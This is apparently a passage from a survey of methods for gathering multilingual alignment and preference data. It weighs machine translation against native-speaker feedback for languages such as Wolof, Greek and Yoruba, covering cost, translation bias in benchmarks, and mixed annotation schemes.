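For some languages, developers can realistically choose only between translated data and almost no data. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) combines machine-translated instructions with existing bilingual material because little digital text exists in Wolof, a West African language. Native speakers checked a random sample of the translations. The developers regard the translated data as imperfect and don't treat it as a substitute for native text.

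Native feedback also costs much more than translation. Al Sahili and colleagues projected a cost of $97 for their whole collection, or less than half a cent per translation. CARE paid its Chinese and Arabic annotators $18 an hour. If three people at that rate each spend two minutes on a pair, its label costs $1.80, more than a hundred times the price of translating a prompt and two responses. This comparison is rough because it leaves out recruitment and checking for native feedback and the original English judgments for translated data. Volunteers can lower the price of each vote, but someone still has to pay for the website and the models' answers.

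Translation also keeps the prompts the same in every language. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali, and keeps the original preferences. Unequal translation quality can still cause differences between the languages.

Local knowledge matters little in mathematics, so translated data should lose less there. Chen and colleagues' results support this, since native instructions had no consistent advantage on MGSM. Even so, the translator's style can distort a mathematics test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained Greek reasoning models on solutions from the same commercial model family that translated the test. Before training, the model solved 95.6% of 250 problems translated by people but only 90.7% of the machine-translated ones. All three fine-tuned versions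 did slightly better on the machine translations than on the human ones. Two therefore appeared better than the original model on the machine translations, but none was better on the human translations. A developer with a limited budget could run the same check with a few hundred human-translated problems.

Translation is less suitable when a task depends on exact wording. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) tests whether models follow detailed instructions, using both machine-translated and localized prompts. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 7.1 points higher on the localized version. Translation errors may have made some instructions hard to follow.

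### Mixed schemes

A developer can reserve human effort for the parts that translation handles worst. In MENLO, the prompts began as English templates with blanks for a country, a nationality or a holiday. Native speakers from each region translated the templates, and the project filled in the blanks with local details. Models wrote responses in each language, and at least three local annotators rated each response for fluency, tone, fit with local customs or local accuracy. The dataset contains 81,014 annotations by 1,934 people. Detailed scoring guides and screening tests helped the annotators reach high agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84).

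Native judgments were useful for training AI judges. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy at predicting a win, loss or tie on held-out pairs rose from 56.3% to 62.6% after reinforcement learning on MENLO, while GPT-4.1, which was not trained on MENLO, reached 59.2%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge on only the English part of the data, and it performed worse across the 47 varieties than it had before training. Hong and colleagues had found that English preference data transferred well, but their test gave much more weight to reasoning and general helpfulness. Judgments about tone and local customs probably transfer less easily.

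The team then trained Qwen3 4B using a MENLO-trained judge as the reward, leaving out local accuracy, which the judges assessed poorly. Human raters in ten languages preferred the new answers in 55.7% of comparisons and the old ones in 35.2%. The average human score rose from 3.31 to 3.67 out of 5. Scores from a separate AI judge, also trained on MENLO, rose from 3.36 to 4.22 in the same languages. Native feedback improved the model, but the AI judge greatly overestimated the improvement, perhaps because the new answers sounded like a caricature of local speech. The experiment didn't include a model trained on translated preferences, so it can't show how much the native judgments added.

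The survey by Zhang and colleagues combined professionally translated prompts and responses with native judgments. This is a good way to compare countries, because everyone chooses from the same answers. But it can't measure a preference for natural wording, since all the non-English responses are translations.

For their general preference data, Aakanksha and colleagues translated only the preferred answers from 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, had Command R+ write a competing answer to each in the target language, and asked GPT-4 to relabel the pairs. The directly written answer won 56% of the time overall, compared with 91% in the similar experiment by Dang and colleagues. The UltraFeedback translations may have been harder to beat because their English originals had already been preferred over another answer. Relabelling was worthwhile in both experiments, because assuming that one kind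 of answer always wins would have mislabelled many pairs.

Human editing is another way to combine human feedback with translated data. *CAPO* takes its pairs of raw and corrected translations from two existing datasets that cover eight languages, including Arabic, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each correction shows that a human editor preferred the corrected version, so no extra annotation is needed. A model trained on these pairs learns which translation is better, but the pairs don't include judgments about which of two answers would help a user more.

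Developers can also use automatic rewards for training and save native speakers' time for evaluation. *SAGA* (2026) scores Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian answers with a grammatical parser and a measure of varied vocabulary, then trains on pairs of answers whose scores differ enough. Native speakers confirmed that the models' grammar had improved. A parser can't detect whether an answer is tactful or true, so the method suits training for fluency but not for values or safety.

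When native examples are very scarce, they may be more useful for evaluation than for training. The Wolof developers left a few thousand Wolof instructions from Aya out of their training data because Aya is one of the few public sources they could use to evaluate the finished models.
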